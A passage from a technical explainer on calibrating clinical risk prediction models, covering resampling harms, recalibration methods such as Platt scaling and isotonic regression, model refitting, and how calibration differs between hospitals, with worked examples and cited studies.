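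van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, tested balancing on simulated patients. They used event rates of 1%, 10% and 30%, between 3 and 24 inputs, and training sets of 2,500 or 5,000 patients. They repeated each combination 2,000 times and tested the resulting logistic regressions on 100,000 new patients. Balancing did not systematically improve the AUROC. But the median calibration intercepts were −4.5 or lower at the 1% event rate, −2.1 or lower at 10%, and −0.7 or lower at 30%. The formula predicts −4.60, −2.20 and −0.85.

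A new intercept brought these medians to between −0.07 and 0.03, except in one case where the undersampled training set had about 25 events for 24 inputs. It could not correct the slope. Oversampling and SMOTE often left the predictions too extreme, probably because the model was fitted too closely to copied or synthetic patients. Undersampling discards most of the data, so it is unsurprising that the slope varied a lot from one run to the next.

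Machine-learning models follow the formula less reliably. Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, retrained models on ten clinical datasets with 605,842 patients in all, changing only the balance of the training data. These are four of their results:

| Predicted event and model | Event rate | Intercept expected from formula | Undersampling | Oversampling | SMOTE |
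|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary disease, logistic regression | 11.1% | −2.08 | −2.12 | −2.08 | −2.05 |
| Self-reported diabetes, neural network | 13.9% | −1.82 | −1.83 | −1.71 | −1.47 |
| Undiagnosed diabetes, boosted trees | 4.0% | −3.18 | −3.42 | −3.27 | −1.81 |
| Intensive care death within 48 hours, boosted trees | 4.6% | −3.03 | −3.16 | −0.91 | −0.36 |

The formula works well for undersampling in every row, but in the last row it fails badly for the other two methods. The Brier scores follow the same pattern, at 0.155 after undersampling but only 0.037 after oversampling, close to the 0.034 of the model trained on the original data. This is probably because boosted trees can learn to recognize the copied patients individually, so the copies have little effect on other patients' predicted risks. If a hospital subtracted 3.03 from the oversampled model's log-odds because it knew the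 training data were balanced, it would turn a slightly faulty model into one that severely under-predicts risk. It is safer to estimate the intercept from outcomes.

Resampling seems to harm calibration while improving discrimination very little. Across all the datasets, the median change in AUROC ranged from −0.002 to −0.01. The one clear gain was in a random forest that predicts low blood sugar in intensive care. Undersampling raised its AUROC from 0.88 to 0.91 but worsened its Brier score from 0.016 to 0.118. However, a case study, *Implications of resampling data to address the class imbalance*, found significantly higher AUROCs for most algorithms, along with over-prediction. It also found higher positive predictive values, which is odd because over-prediction normally adds false alerts. The test data may have been balanced too, which could explain this result.

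Some developers accept the distortion that resampling causes in predicted risks and plan to correct it afterward. *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance* proposes such a correction, after finding that uncorrected models were very poorly calibrated on simulated data and on patients from a stroke trial. But Andersen and colleagues report that standard recalibration could not fully correct the distortion in a simulation of several machine-learning methods by Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2025), *The Harms of Class Imbalance Corrections for Machine Learning Based Prediction Models*. A developer who wants more alerts can instead train on the original data and lower the alert threshold, which avoids the distortion.

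### A new intercept and slope

Adding a slope lets the correction pull predictions together or spread them apart. Statisticians call this logistic recalibration. For the "too extreme" model on the example ward, the best fit is *a* = −1.03 and *b* = 0.59:

| Group | True risk | Original prediction | After a new intercept | After a new intercept and slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
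| Moderate | 4% | 2% | 2% | 3.4% |
| High | 15% | 20% | 20% | 14% |
| Very high | 40% | 82% | 82% | 47% |

The corrected risks are close to the true risks but not exact, because a straight line on the log-odds scale cannot pass through all four groups. The same correction doesn't help the model whose calibration curve crosses the diagonal several times, because that model already has an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1, so the fit returns the same predictions.

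The ranking of patients by predicted risk, and so the AUROC, stays the same as long as *b* is above 0. A negative *b* would mean that patients with higher predicted risks had fewer events. The hospital should then look for an error in the data or abandon the model.

Estimating the slope takes more data than estimating the intercept. For a correct model on the example ward, 200 events would give a 95% interval for the slope of about 0.91 to 1.09. With 20 events, the interval would be about 0.7 to 1.3, so a hospital that used the estimated slope to correct a good model could easily make it worse.

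The patients used for recalibration must also be new to the model. If developers estimate the calibration slope from the training patients, it comes out near 1 even when the model is overfitted, so recalibration doesn't correct the overfitting. Developers therefore set aside some patients for recalibration and others for the final test.

### Platt scaling

Machine-learning researchers know almost the same method as Platt scaling. John Platt, a computer scientist at Microsoft, proposed it in 1999 for support vector machines, a type of model that separates two classes with a boundary and outputs a score for how far a case lies from it. The score has no units and can be any number. Platt turned it into a probability with a logistic curve:

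log-odds of the event = *a* + *b* × score

Platt's method chooses the two numbers that make the observed outcomes most likely. To discourage overconfidence, Platt also replaced the outcomes 1 and 0 with values slightly below 1 and slightly above 0. On the example ward, with 200 events and 9,800 non-events, these values would be 0.995 and 0.0001. Many later versions leave out this step.

If the score is the log-odds of a predicted risk, Platt scaling is logistic recalibration, and Xu, Maity and Dubin (2025), in *Diagnosis-based mortality prediction for intensive care unit patients via transfer learning*, use the two names for one method. But some analysts put the predicted probability itself into the formula, and then the result can be very different. This is what each version does to the model whose odds are three times too low:

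| Group | True risk | Original prediction | Fitted to log-odds | Fitted to raw probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.5% | 0.17% | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| Moderate | 4% | 1.4% | 4% | 1.7% |
| High | 15% | 5.6% | 15% | 4.7% |
| Very high | 40% | 18% | 40% | 55% |

Both versions predict 200 events in total, but the raw-probability version leaves the high group below the 10% threshold, with an even lower prediction than before. Its curve gives every percentage point equal weight across the scale. The odds rise eightfold from the low group to the moderate group, but the probability rises by only 1.2 points, so the curve hardly separates them. The few patients at the top, who are many points away from the rest, largely determine its shape.

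The version of Platt scaling matters most for rare events, where nearly all predictions are close to zero. Readers can't tell which version was used from the statement "we applied Platt scaling" alone.

### Isotonic regression and other curves

Isotonic regression assumes only that risk never decreases as the prediction rises, which is a weaker assumption than Platt scaling makes. It corrects the predictions with a step function that never decreases, chosen to minimize squared error.

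The usual way to find it is the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm. In this example, an analyst has sorted patients by predicted risk into six groups of equal size:

| Group | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed event rate | 1% | 3% | 2% | 10% | 8% | 30% |
| Corrected risk | 1% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 9% | 9% | 30% |

The algorithm starts at the lowest group and moves up. The rate rises from 1% to 3%, which is allowed, but then falls to 2%, so the algorithm pools groups 2 and 3 and gives both their average, 2.5%. It checks that this is still above group 1's rate of 1%, then continues. Group 4 is higher, at 10%, but group 5 falls to 8%, so the algorithm gives both 9%. Group 6 is higher again and keeps its rate of 30%.

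One merge can lead to another. If group 4 had a rate of 1%, below the 2.5% of the pair before it, the algorithm would merge all three groups at 2%. If the groups differ in size, the average gives larger groups more weight. In practice, each patient usually starts as a separate group with a rate of 0% or 100%, and the algorithm merges groups until none has a lower rate than the one before it.

The predictions on the example ward take only four values, and isotonic regression would replace each value with the observed event rate in its group. It could therefore correct the model whose curve crosses the diagonal several times, which logistic recalibration cannot do.

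Pooling also creates ties. Groups 4 and 5 now have the same corrected risk, so an alarm with a threshold between 8% and 10% must include both groups or neither. If a response team can visit only one of two tied patients, the corrected risk doesn't help them choose. The hospital can keep the original score for ranking tied patients and use the corrected risk for everything else.

The top of the scale is a bigger problem, because few patients have high predicted risks. Suppose every patient-day in the very high group had a slightly different prediction but the same true risk of 40%. There is a 40% chance that the patient-day with the highest prediction is followed by an event. If it is, isotonic regression gives that prediction a corrected risk of 100%, and every later patient with a prediction at least that high also gets 100%. The same overfitting produces corrected risks of exactly 0 at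 the bottom of the scale.

An analyst can replace each predicted risk with the height of the spline or loess curve at that point on the calibration plot. This avoids sudden steps in the corrected risks, but the curve can slope downward where data are sparse, which would reverse the ranking of patients in that range. Van Calster and colleagues recommend 200 events and 200 non-events for drawing such a curve, and this is also a sensible minimum for using one to correct risks.

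### Temperature scaling and beta calibration

Temperature scaling comes from research on neural networks, which are often overconfident. It divides the log-odds by a single number, the temperature. A temperature above 1 moves every prediction toward 50%, and one below 1 moves it away. The method is logistic recalibration without the intercept, which makes it a poor choice for rare events. For the example ward's under-predicting model, the best temperature is about 1.3, which gives risks of roughly 0.7%, 3.6%, 10% and 24%. The average prediction improves, but only because the method has narrowed a spread that was already correct.

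Beta calibration uses three numbers:

new log-odds = *a* × ln(*p*) − *b* × ln(1 − *p*) + *c*

When *a* equals *b*, this is logistic recalibration. When they differ, the curve can stretch the low and high ends of the scale by different amounts. On a ward where nearly all risks are small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to 0 for most patients, so the data provide little information about *b*. The extra flexibility is more useful when events are common.

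### Refitting the model

All of these methods give the same correction to patients with the same predicted risk. If a model under-predicts for patients over 80 and over-predicts for younger ones, as NEWS did in Denmark, a new intercept that reduces one error will increase the other. The reporting guideline *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* similarly notes that when the effects of inputs differ between populations, changing the intercept or slope may not be enough, and researchers may have to re-estimate the individual effects.

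A refit keeps the same inputs but estimates every weight from local data. It can improve the ranking by changing how much each input counts, but it can also make the ranking worse because it has more weights to estimate, and each can be wrong. For the model in *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, a new intercept requires estimating 1 number, logistic recalibration 2, and a refit 15. Refitting a model as complex as eCARTv5 would amount to building a new one. Binuya and colleagues found no guidance on updating complex models such as deep neural networks. A hospital that buys its model from a vendor may not be able to refit it.

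Xu, Maity and Dubin adapted a general model to individual diagnoses, using data on intensive care patients in the United States. They first trained one model on patients with 17 different diagnoses to predict death in hospital. For each diagnosis, they then kept the general model's log-odds as a fixed starting point and estimated adjustments to the effects of the inputs, with a penalty that set most small adjustments to zero. The predictions for a diagnosis with few patients therefore stayed close to those of the general model.

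In these results, the performance of a full refit depended on the amount of data. For sepsis, with 8,512 patients and 1,363 deaths, boosted trees trained on that diagnosis alone had an AUROC of 0.85, against 0.84 for the general model and 0.85 for the adjusted one. For a diagnosis with 954 patients and 75 deaths, the separate model had an AUROC of 0.83, and the other two had 0.86. That gap is no larger than the variation between test samples, but a separate model would be expected to do worse with less data.

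### Choosing how much to change

Analysts can use a closed testing procedure to decide which correction the data justify. *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression* extends it from two possible outcomes to several. For a model with two outcomes, it goes like this:

1. Compare the original model with a full refit. If the refit does not fit significantly better, keep the original.
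2. Otherwise, compare a new intercept with the refit. If the refit is not significantly better, use the new intercept.
3. Otherwise, compare a new intercept and slope with the refit. If the refit is not significantly better, use the intercept and slope. If it is, use the refit.

Each comparison is a likelihood ratio test. The likelihood is the probability a model gives to the outcomes that occurred, and the test statistic is twice the difference between the logarithms of the two likelihoods. The refit always fits at least as well because it has more numbers to adjust, so the test checks whether the improvement is larger than those extra numbers would produce by chance.

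On the example ward, a refit could estimate a separate risk for each of the four groups. With 1,000 patient-days and 20 events in the usual proportions, comparing the refit with the under-predicting model gives a statistic of about 16 for four extra parameters (*P* = 0.003), so the procedure rejects the original model. The original model with a new intercept fits as well as the refit, so the procedure correctly stops there.

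With 400 patient-days and 8 events, the statistic is about 6.3 (*P* = 0.18), and the procedure keeps a model whose predicted odds are a third of what they should be. The Hosmer–Lemeshow test has the same weakness. A hospital with few events could reasonably skip the first step and look at the intercept and its interval, since one number is much easier to estimate than four. With very large samples, the procedure recommends a refit to repair errors too small to matter to patients. It also ignores the alert threshold, so its result doesn't show whether an error is harmless or stops alerts from firing.

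### How the methods compare on patients

The studies below mostly predict things other than deterioration on a ward, but they show how the corrections behave with realistic amounts of data.

Ghawami (2026), in *Good Rankings, Wrong Probabilities*, examined three models that predict breast cancer survival from microscope images and genetic data. The study split 1,004 patients, 149 of whom died or had another recorded event, into five parts and used each once as the test set. A version of the Hosmer–Lemeshow test rejected the calibration of the three models in 5, 5 and 4 of the five parts. After Platt scaling, fitted to the raw survival probabilities, the counts fell to 1, 2 and 3. After isotonic regression, fitted to about 360 patients, the count was 4 for all three models. Platt scaling did not change how the models ranked patients. Each test set had only about 30 events, so some of the passes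 may reflect the test's low statistical power, which affects both methods equally.

*Predicting Donor Kidney Discard Using Machine Learning* (Schliephacke, Schult and colleagues, 2026) used data from 4,080 German organ donors to predict whether surgeons would transplant at least one of a donor's kidneys, which they did for 77% of donors. The researchers fitted Platt scaling and isotonic regression on 490 donors and tested them on another 817. Before correction, the calibration slopes ranged from 0.13 for a single decision tree to 1.82 for a random forest. Platt scaling brought the slopes of all the models to between 0.79 and 1.00. Isotonic regression brought them to between 0.51 and 0.83, so the predictions were still too extreme, and it never gave a better Brier score than Platt scaling.

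In the same study, temperature scaling brought the random forest's intercept close to 0, left the boosted trees' intercept at 0.49, and made the decision tree's intercept worse.

One of the models, a logistic regression, did not need correcting, with an intercept of −0.01 and a slope of 1.02. Platt scaling moved the intercept to −0.14 because the sample of 490 donors was small. That error is modest, but it shows that recalibration can make a model's calibration worse, so a hospital should first decide whether to recalibrate at all.

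Results from even fewer patients are not very informative. In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, Eniolade (2026) fitted corrections for five kidney disease models on 60 patients and tested them on 61. All five models ranked the test patients perfectly. Isotonic regression improved four of the models, giving them ECEs between 0.000 and 0.022, while Platt scaling raised the ECE of a support vector machine from 0.031 to 0.307. Eniolade suggests that the support vector machine's scores did not rise steadily with the true risk, which is hard to reconcile with a perfect ranking.

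When Eniolade applied the best version of each model to 97 patients in Boston, the ECEs rose to between 0.68 and 0.76. Only 24% of these patients had kidney disease, compared with 62.5% in the original data, and 7 of the 24 inputs were missing. Poor discrimination was a bigger problem than the lower event rate. The AUROCs had fallen to between 0.48 and 0.58, about what guessing would achieve, so recalibration could do little more than give every patient a risk of about 24%.

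A large sample does not guarantee a good correction. *Scalable Clinical Data Infrastructure and Comparative ML Evaluation for Hospitalisation Risk Prediction* (Aslam, Chapman and colleagues, 2026) describes three models trained on 570,125 people aged 65 or over in the United Kingdom to predict emergency hospital admission within a year. About 20% were admitted. The researchers gave extra weight to these people during training and then applied Platt scaling. On 63,347 other people, the calibration slopes were 0.82 for a logistic regression, 0.76 for a random forest and 0.39 for a neural network.

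These slopes are surprisingly low, because logistic recalibration gives a slope of exactly 1 on the people used to fit it, and the slope should stay near 1 for others from the same source unless the fitting group was small. Perhaps the researchers fitted the curve to raw probabilities, or to people from the models' training data. The ECE would not have revealed the problem, since the neural network had the worst slope but the lowest ECE, at 0.008. Isotonic regression did not fix that model either, because its corrected curve dropped sharply at predicted risks above 50%.

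Calibration has been studied less in language models that read clinical notes. *CURA* (2026), which proposes a way to train these models for better calibration, reports that the great majority of studies judge their risk predictions mainly by how well they rank patients. Correcting the predicted risk may not be enough if a language model also explains it to the reader. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) tested how language models put predicted likelihoods into words and found that their wording was generally consistent but did not match the probabilities well. It concludes that improving the statistics behind the predictions cannot fix this alone.

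The best evidence on correcting a hospital model after balanced training comes from Uddin, Bhuiyan and Orpita (2026), in *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model*. Their neural network predicts whether patients who have been in intensive care for 48 hours will die in hospital. They trained it on 14,172 stays at one Boston hospital, 13.1% of which ended in death, sampling the stays so that deaths and survivals were about equally common. They then fitted Platt scaling to the network's log-odds on 3,037 other stays, with deaths at their natural frequency.

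At the same hospital, the correction removed most of the calibration error, lowering the ECE from 0.17–0.19 to 0.010–0.015. The intercept was within 0.05 of zero and the slope was between 0.90 and 0.98, both for stays from the same years and for two later periods.

The researchers next applied the model, with its Boston correction, to 54,696 stays in 205 other American hospitals. The correction still removed most of the error, because most of it came from the balanced training, which does not depend on the hospital. Before correction, the Brier score was 0.174, worse than the 0.105 of a constant prediction. The correction lowered it to 0.088. The intercept was then −0.08, so the average predicted risk was nearly right.

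But the slope was 0.72, so when the model gave one patient ten times the odds of another, the real odds differed only about fivefold. Boosted trees trained on the same Boston patients had a better slope in the other hospitals, 0.84, but a worse intercept, −0.40. Uddin and colleagues call this meaningful miscalibration and conclude that the model would need a separate correction for each new setting before being used there.

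## How calibration differs from hospital to hospital

Researchers use "drift" for two different problems. A model can be calibrated at one hospital and miscalibrated at another in the same year. *A clinical-deep learning model for prolonged length of stay* (Hu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses "calibration drift" for this gap between two hospitals. A model can also start out calibrated at a hospital and become miscalibrated as that hospital's patients, treatments and records change. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) uses the term for this change over the years. It is clearer to reserve "drift" for change over time. Gaps between hospitals need a different kind of study that compares many hospitals in the same period.

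### One model at two hospitals

The gap Hu and colleagues found is a simple case of under-prediction. Before surgery, their model estimates the chance that a patient will stay in hospital for more than 12 days after a planned repair of an abdominal aortic aneurysm, a bulge in the body's main artery. It uses age, diabetes, two blood results, the width of the aneurysm and two features that a neural network extracts from a CT scan. The researchers built it at one hospital in Guangxi, China, and tested it at another. Under-prediction works the same way in models that predict deterioration instead of a long stay.

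| | Hospital where the model was built | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 556 | 232 |
| Event rate (stay over 12 days) | 20.5% | 35.3% |
| AUROC | 0.971 | 0.958 |
| Calibration intercept | 0.005 | 1.633 |
| Calibration slope | 1.007 | 0.859 |
| Sensitivity at a 30% threshold | 91.2% | 73.2% |
| Positive predictive value at a 30% threshold | 78.8% | 93.8% |

The model ranked patients almost as well at the second hospital, but its calibration intercept there was 1.63, so the real odds of a long stay were about five times the predicted odds. The slope is compatible with 1 (95% interval 0.63 to 1.09), so roughly the same correction to the odds would suit all patients. A patient with a predicted risk of 30% would have had a real risk of about 70%. With 30% as the threshold for flagging patients, the model missed 22 of the 82 long stays, although nearly all the patients it flagged did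 stay long.

The difference in event rates accounts for less than half of this, since the formula for a changed event rate gives a new intercept of only 0.75. The remainder suggests that patients with the same inputs stayed longer at the second hospital, and Hu and colleagues point to discharge policies, care pathways and referral patterns. The 12-day cut-off makes the model very sensitive to such differences. The middle half of the second hospital's patients stayed between 11.5 and 13 days, so keeping every patient one day longer would turn many ordinary stays into events.

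### Forty-seven children's hospitals

Measuring how common such gaps are takes more than two hospitals. In *Validation of 30-Day Pediatric Hospital Readmission Risk Prediction Models*, Carroll, Hall and colleagues (2025) tested three models from a single American children's hospital at 47 others. The models predict whether a child will return to the same hospital within 30 days of discharge. The "new admission" model is for children aged six months or more with no hospital stay in the previous six months, the "recent admission" model is for children of the same age who have had a stay in that period, and the "young infant" model is for babies under six months. Each uses four to seven predictors. The researchers estimated the weights from the original hospital's billing records for 2016 to 2018, then applied them to 835,169 discharges from the other hospitals in 2019.

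| Model | Event rate, original hospital | Event rate, other hospitals | AUROC, original hospital | Median AUROC, others (range) | Adequately calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New admission | 7.2% | 5.9% | 0.65 | 0.64 (0.60–0.68) | 9 of 47 |
| Recent admission | 35.1% | 30.1% | 0.73 | 0.73 (0.64–0.80) | 3 of 47 |
| Young infant | 11.1% | 7.6% | 0.67 | 0.65 (0.53–0.74) | 9 of 47 |

All the figures in the table are for 2019. The models ranked children less well that year than in the 2016–2018 data, even at the original hospital, so the decline has little to do with moving the models between hospitals. The median AUROC at the other hospitals in 2019 was within 0.02 of the original hospital's. Calibration was much less consistent, and the recent admission model, which ranked children best, was adequately calibrated at the fewest hospitals.

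Carroll and colleagues plot the model's calibration curves for four hospitals. At the first, the points follow the diagonal. At the second, the model under-predicts across the whole range. Its under-prediction grows with risk at the third hospital, and its over-prediction grows with risk at the fourth. A new intercept would correct the predictions at the second hospital. The last two also need new slopes, one steeper and the other shallower, so no single correction would work for all four.

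Carroll and colleagues judged calibration by testing whether the intercept differed significantly from 0 and the slope from 1, and 3 of the 47 hospitals passed. As with the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, larger hospitals are more likely to fail for the same size of error. On average, each hospital had about 3,600 discharges and 1,100 readmissions for the recent admission model, which is enough data that a hospital could fail because the model predicted an average risk of 28.4% when the real figure was 30%. If the model had been calibrated everywhere, around 90% of hospitals should have passed, so the differences are real. But the count doesn't show how many are large enough to affect a decision.

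### Models closer to a ward alarm

Singh, Mhasawade and Chunara (2022), in *Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models*, studied deaths among intensive care patients in the United States. They took the ten hospitals with the most stays in a national database, trained a logistic regression at each one and tested it at the others. Each model used 14 inputs from the first day in intensive care. To keep the comparison fair, they drew 1,631 stays from every hospital, and they repeated the process on 100 random samples.

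The median AUROC was 0.80 and the median calibration slope was 0.85, with the middle half of the slopes between 0.73 and 0.98. Most slopes were below 1, which means the predictions were too extreme, as with the Boston intensive care model, whose slope was 0.72 elsewhere. Moving to a new hospital explains only part of this, because the median drop in slope from held-out patients at the training hospital was 0.07. Much of the problem was probably overfitting, since a sample of 1,631 stays may contain only about 100 deaths. Singh and colleagues report no intercepts, so the average predicted risks could have been much too high or much too low.

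*Deep learning-based in-hospital mortality prediction using long-term sequential data in ICU patients* reports predicted risks that were too close together in external data. Models can also become worse at ranking patients by risk when they are used on data from a different hospital. In *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare*, mortality models lost between about 0.06 and 0.115 of AUROC when moved from one hospital dataset to another.

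A Dutch model for COVID-19 patients is much closer to a ward alarm. In *Development and validation of an early warning model for hospitalized COVID-19 patients*, Smit, Krijthe and colleagues (2022) used 3,514 admissions to six hospitals to predict, once a day for each patient, intensive care admission or unexpected death within 24 hours. Because they expected hospitals to differ, each month they trained a random forest for each hospital on the other five hospitals' past data, then recalibrated it with isotonic regression on that hospital's own past data.

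The overall intercept of 0.03 was very good, but the slope was 0.79, possibly because some hospitals had few events. According to Smit and colleagues' supplement, one hospital had only 18 intensive care admissions before the simulated launch in August 2020 and another had 19, and isotonic regression easily overfits such sparse data. Opposite errors at different hospitals can also cancel out, leaving an overall intercept near 0. Smit and colleagues therefore drew a separate curve for each of the six hospitals, with an enlarged view of predicted risks below 20%, where most ward patients fall.

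Differences can be larger between countries. *Validation of prognostic models predicting mortality or ICU admission* tested four COVID-19 models on 11,338 patients in nine low- and middle-income countries. All four were severely miscalibrated. Three over-predicted risk, especially at higher predicted risks, and one under-predicted it across the whole range. Calibration varied considerably from country to country.

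### The Epic sepsis models

Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. An outside test in 2021 found an AUROC of 0.63, which hurt the model's reputation. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83 across external tests. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* reports a pooled value of 0.65, with almost all of the variation between results due to real differences rather than chance. Epic has since replaced this model, but more than 100 organizations still used it in August 2025.

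The second version, released in 2022, uses boosted trees, and each customer retrains it on local records before switching it on. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. At all four, it ranked patients better than the first version did. For each system, the researchers found the cutoff score, on a scale from 0 to 100, that caught 60% of sepsis cases.

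| Health system | Event rate | AUROC | Score that caught 60% of cases | Positive predictive value at that score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

A hospital that borrowed an alarm threshold from another system could get very different results. At Emory's threshold of 37, Michigan would catch well under 60% of its sepsis cases. This alone doesn't prove miscalibration, because a model that separates patients poorly, as it did at Michigan, gives those with sepsis lower scores even if every predicted risk is correct.

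The last column shows that the same score stood for different risks at different hospitals. Visits that reached a score of 29 in Oregon involved sepsis more often than visits that reached 35 at MetroHealth. The scores also don't work as percentages. If they did, the positive predictive value would be at least as high as the threshold, but it was 1 point lower at Michigan and 15 points lower at MetroHealth. Part of this gap may come from the method, which counts a visit as soon as one score reaches the threshold and so includes brief, accidental spikes.

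Less evidence is available on the calibration of the Epic Deterioration Index. The Yale New Haven comparison assessed how well the index ranked patients by risk but not its calibration, so other hospitals can't use the results to work out what risk a given score represents.

### Why hospitals differ

*Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, a review of sepsis models in intensive care, lists differences in coding, measurement frequency, missing data, treatment and patient mix. How each difference affects calibration depends on how it changes the relation between predicted and true log-odds. A difference that adds the same amount to every patient's true log-odds changes the calibration intercept, while one that makes the inputs more or less informative than they were in the training data changes the slope.

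| Difference at the new hospital | Intercept | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| More events, for reasons the inputs miss | Above 0 | Little change |
| Staff give a treatment that is an input to less sick patients | Below 0 | Usually below 1 |
| Noisier measurements | Little change | Below 1 |
| More precise measurements | Little change | Above 1 |
| Broader definition of the event | Above 0 | Depends on which patients it adds |
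| Missing input filled in as normal | Above 0 | Either way |

A slope below 1 is weak evidence of a difference between hospitals, because overfitting also produces one.

**Event rate and referral.** Specialist hospitals receive sicker patients. In one study that Van Calster and colleagues describe, 26% of women with an ovarian tumor at cancer centers had a malignant one, compared with 10% at other hospitals. Such a difference causes miscalibration only if the model's inputs don't capture the reason for it. ADNEX, the ovarian tumor model, uses hospital type as an input, along with features such as tumor size. In *Clustered flexible calibration plots for binary outcomes using random effects modeling* (2025), Barreñada, De Cock Campo and colleagues tested it on 2,489 patients from 17 hospitals, which they merged into 14 groups. The share of malignant tumors ranged from 16% to 72% between groups,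 and the average predicted risk from 10% to 53%. The predictions therefore reflected much of the variation, but they were too low overall.

**Care practice.** Some models use treatments as inputs, and treatments depend on local habits. PRE-DELIRIC, a Dutch model that predicts delirium (sudden confusion) in intensive care, includes the use of sedatives. Suppose the original hospitals sedate only their sickest patients, and a model trained there multiplies the odds of delirium by four for anyone sedated. At a unit that sedates nearly everyone on a ventilator, the model would also quadruple the odds for a sedated patient recovering from routine surgery. Its predictions would be too high on average and too spread out, because sedation is a weaker sign of risk at that unit.

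The first Epic sepsis model used antibiotics as an input, so it partly reflected what doctors already suspected. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, cite a study in which the model's AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47 when researchers kept only the predictions made before treatment began. At a hospital where doctors prescribe antibiotics early for many mild infections, the model would give high scores to patients at low risk.

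**Measurement and recording.** Better measurements at a new hospital can make a model perform worse, as Van Calster and colleagues point out. Suppose nurses at the first hospital estimate breathing rates by eye, and a fifth of the variation in the recorded rates is random error. A model with breathing rate as its only input would learn an effect about 20% too small. At a hospital where monitors count breaths exactly, its predictions would be too close together, with a calibration slope of about 1.25. If the model were instead developed on the exact measurements and used with the noisy ones, the slope would be about 0.8.

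Clinicians' judgment adds more variation. In another study of ovarian tumors, the share of patients recorded as using hormonal therapy ranged from roughly 0 to 20% across clinicians. A survey later showed that the clinicians disagreed about what counted as hormonal therapy and that some had asked about it more thoroughly than others.

Models can also learn from how the data were recorded. Van Calster and colleagues describe a neural network that detected hip fractures on X-rays with an AUROC of 0.78. When researchers compared patients of similar age, pain and other characteristics, the AUROC fell to 0.67. When they also matched on scanner and order priority, it fell to 0.52, little better than guessing. The network had apparently relied on signs of which patients the staff were worried about, and those signs would differ at a hospital with other scanners and routines.

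Definitions of the same event can vary considerably. A review of 27 studies of delirium models found ten ways of identifying delirium, from structured bedside tests to reading old charts. Some staff checked for delirium once a day and others more often, and its incidence varied widely as a result.

Dutta and colleagues measured the effect of the definition of sepsis alone. They ran the second Epic sepsis model on 198,494 visits to nine Mass General Brigham hospitals, then kept the predictions the same while counting sepsis in three standard ways.

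| Definition | Main use | Event rate | ECE | Event rate plus ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research | 2.9% | 0.05 | 7.9% |
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reports | 1.2% | 0.07 | 8.2% |
| Adult Sepsis Event | National surveillance | 2.0% | 0.06 | 8.0% |

Each ECE is larger than the event rate, which under-prediction alone could not cause. If the model over-predicted at every level of risk, its average prediction would be the event rate plus the ECE. All three sums are about 8%, as expected when the predictions are the same. Read as percentages, the scores were nearly three times too high for Sepsis-3 and nearly seven times too high for SEP-1. Dutta and colleagues warn that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk, but they interpret the lower ECE for Sepsis-3, the definition used in training, as better agreement. The simpler explanation is that more events meet the Sepsis-3 definition.

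Transfers between hospitals can change the number of recorded events even when all hospitals use the same definition. After August 2020, two of the six Dutch hospitals transferred 20.5% and 24.9% of their COVID-19 patients to other hospitals, and deterioration after a transfer did not count as an event. These two hospitals also had the lowest rates of intensive care admission, 8.7% and 7.4%. Transfers can't be the full explanation, because a third hospital transferred 20.1% of its patients and still admitted 17.4% to intensive care. The readmission models have a similar weakness, since a child's return to a different hospital does not count as a readmission.

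A predictor may be missing from the data or arrive too late to use. Carroll and colleagues had no record of whether a child was under a medical or surgical team, so they inferred it from operating-room charges and procedure codes. Epic advises customers to ignore first-hour scores from its second sepsis model if no blood count is available, which makes the model less useful at a hospital with a slow laboratory. Wong and colleagues therefore had to exclude the 9.8% to 30.1% of sepsis cases at the four systems that met the sepsis criteria within that hour and without a blood count.

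Software often treats a missing test result as normal. If a hospital rarely measures lactate, a blood marker of poor circulation, the predicted risk will be too low for untested patients whose lactate is high. Smit and colleagues avoided some of this error by dropping any predictor that was missing more than half the time. This left 18 of 47 candidate predictors, none of them a blood test.

### Combining curves from many hospitals

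Pooling patients from many hospitals into one calibration curve is easy but hides opposite errors. Suppose two hospitals of equal size use the same model, and its predicted odds are half the true odds at one and double the true odds at the other. Among patients with a predicted risk of 10%, the event rate is 18% at the first hospital and 5% at the second. The pooled curve shows an event rate of 12%, which understates the error at both hospitals. Its confidence band is also too narrow, because patients at the same hospital are more alike than the calculation assumes.

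Barreñada and colleagues propose three methods that distinguish between hospitals. All three treat the hospitals in a study as a sample from a larger population of hospitals and estimate how much calibration varies within that population.

*Clustered group calibration* divides each hospital's patients into ten groups by predicted risk, then averages the matching groups across hospitals. Its weakness is that matching groups can have very different risks. The top tenth might have an average risk of 8% at a quiet hospital and 40% at a specialist one.

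*Two-stage meta-analysis* fits a smooth calibration curve at each hospital and takes its height at 99 or 100 evenly spaced predicted risks. At each predicted risk, it averages the curves' heights on the log-odds scale, giving more weight to more precise curves.

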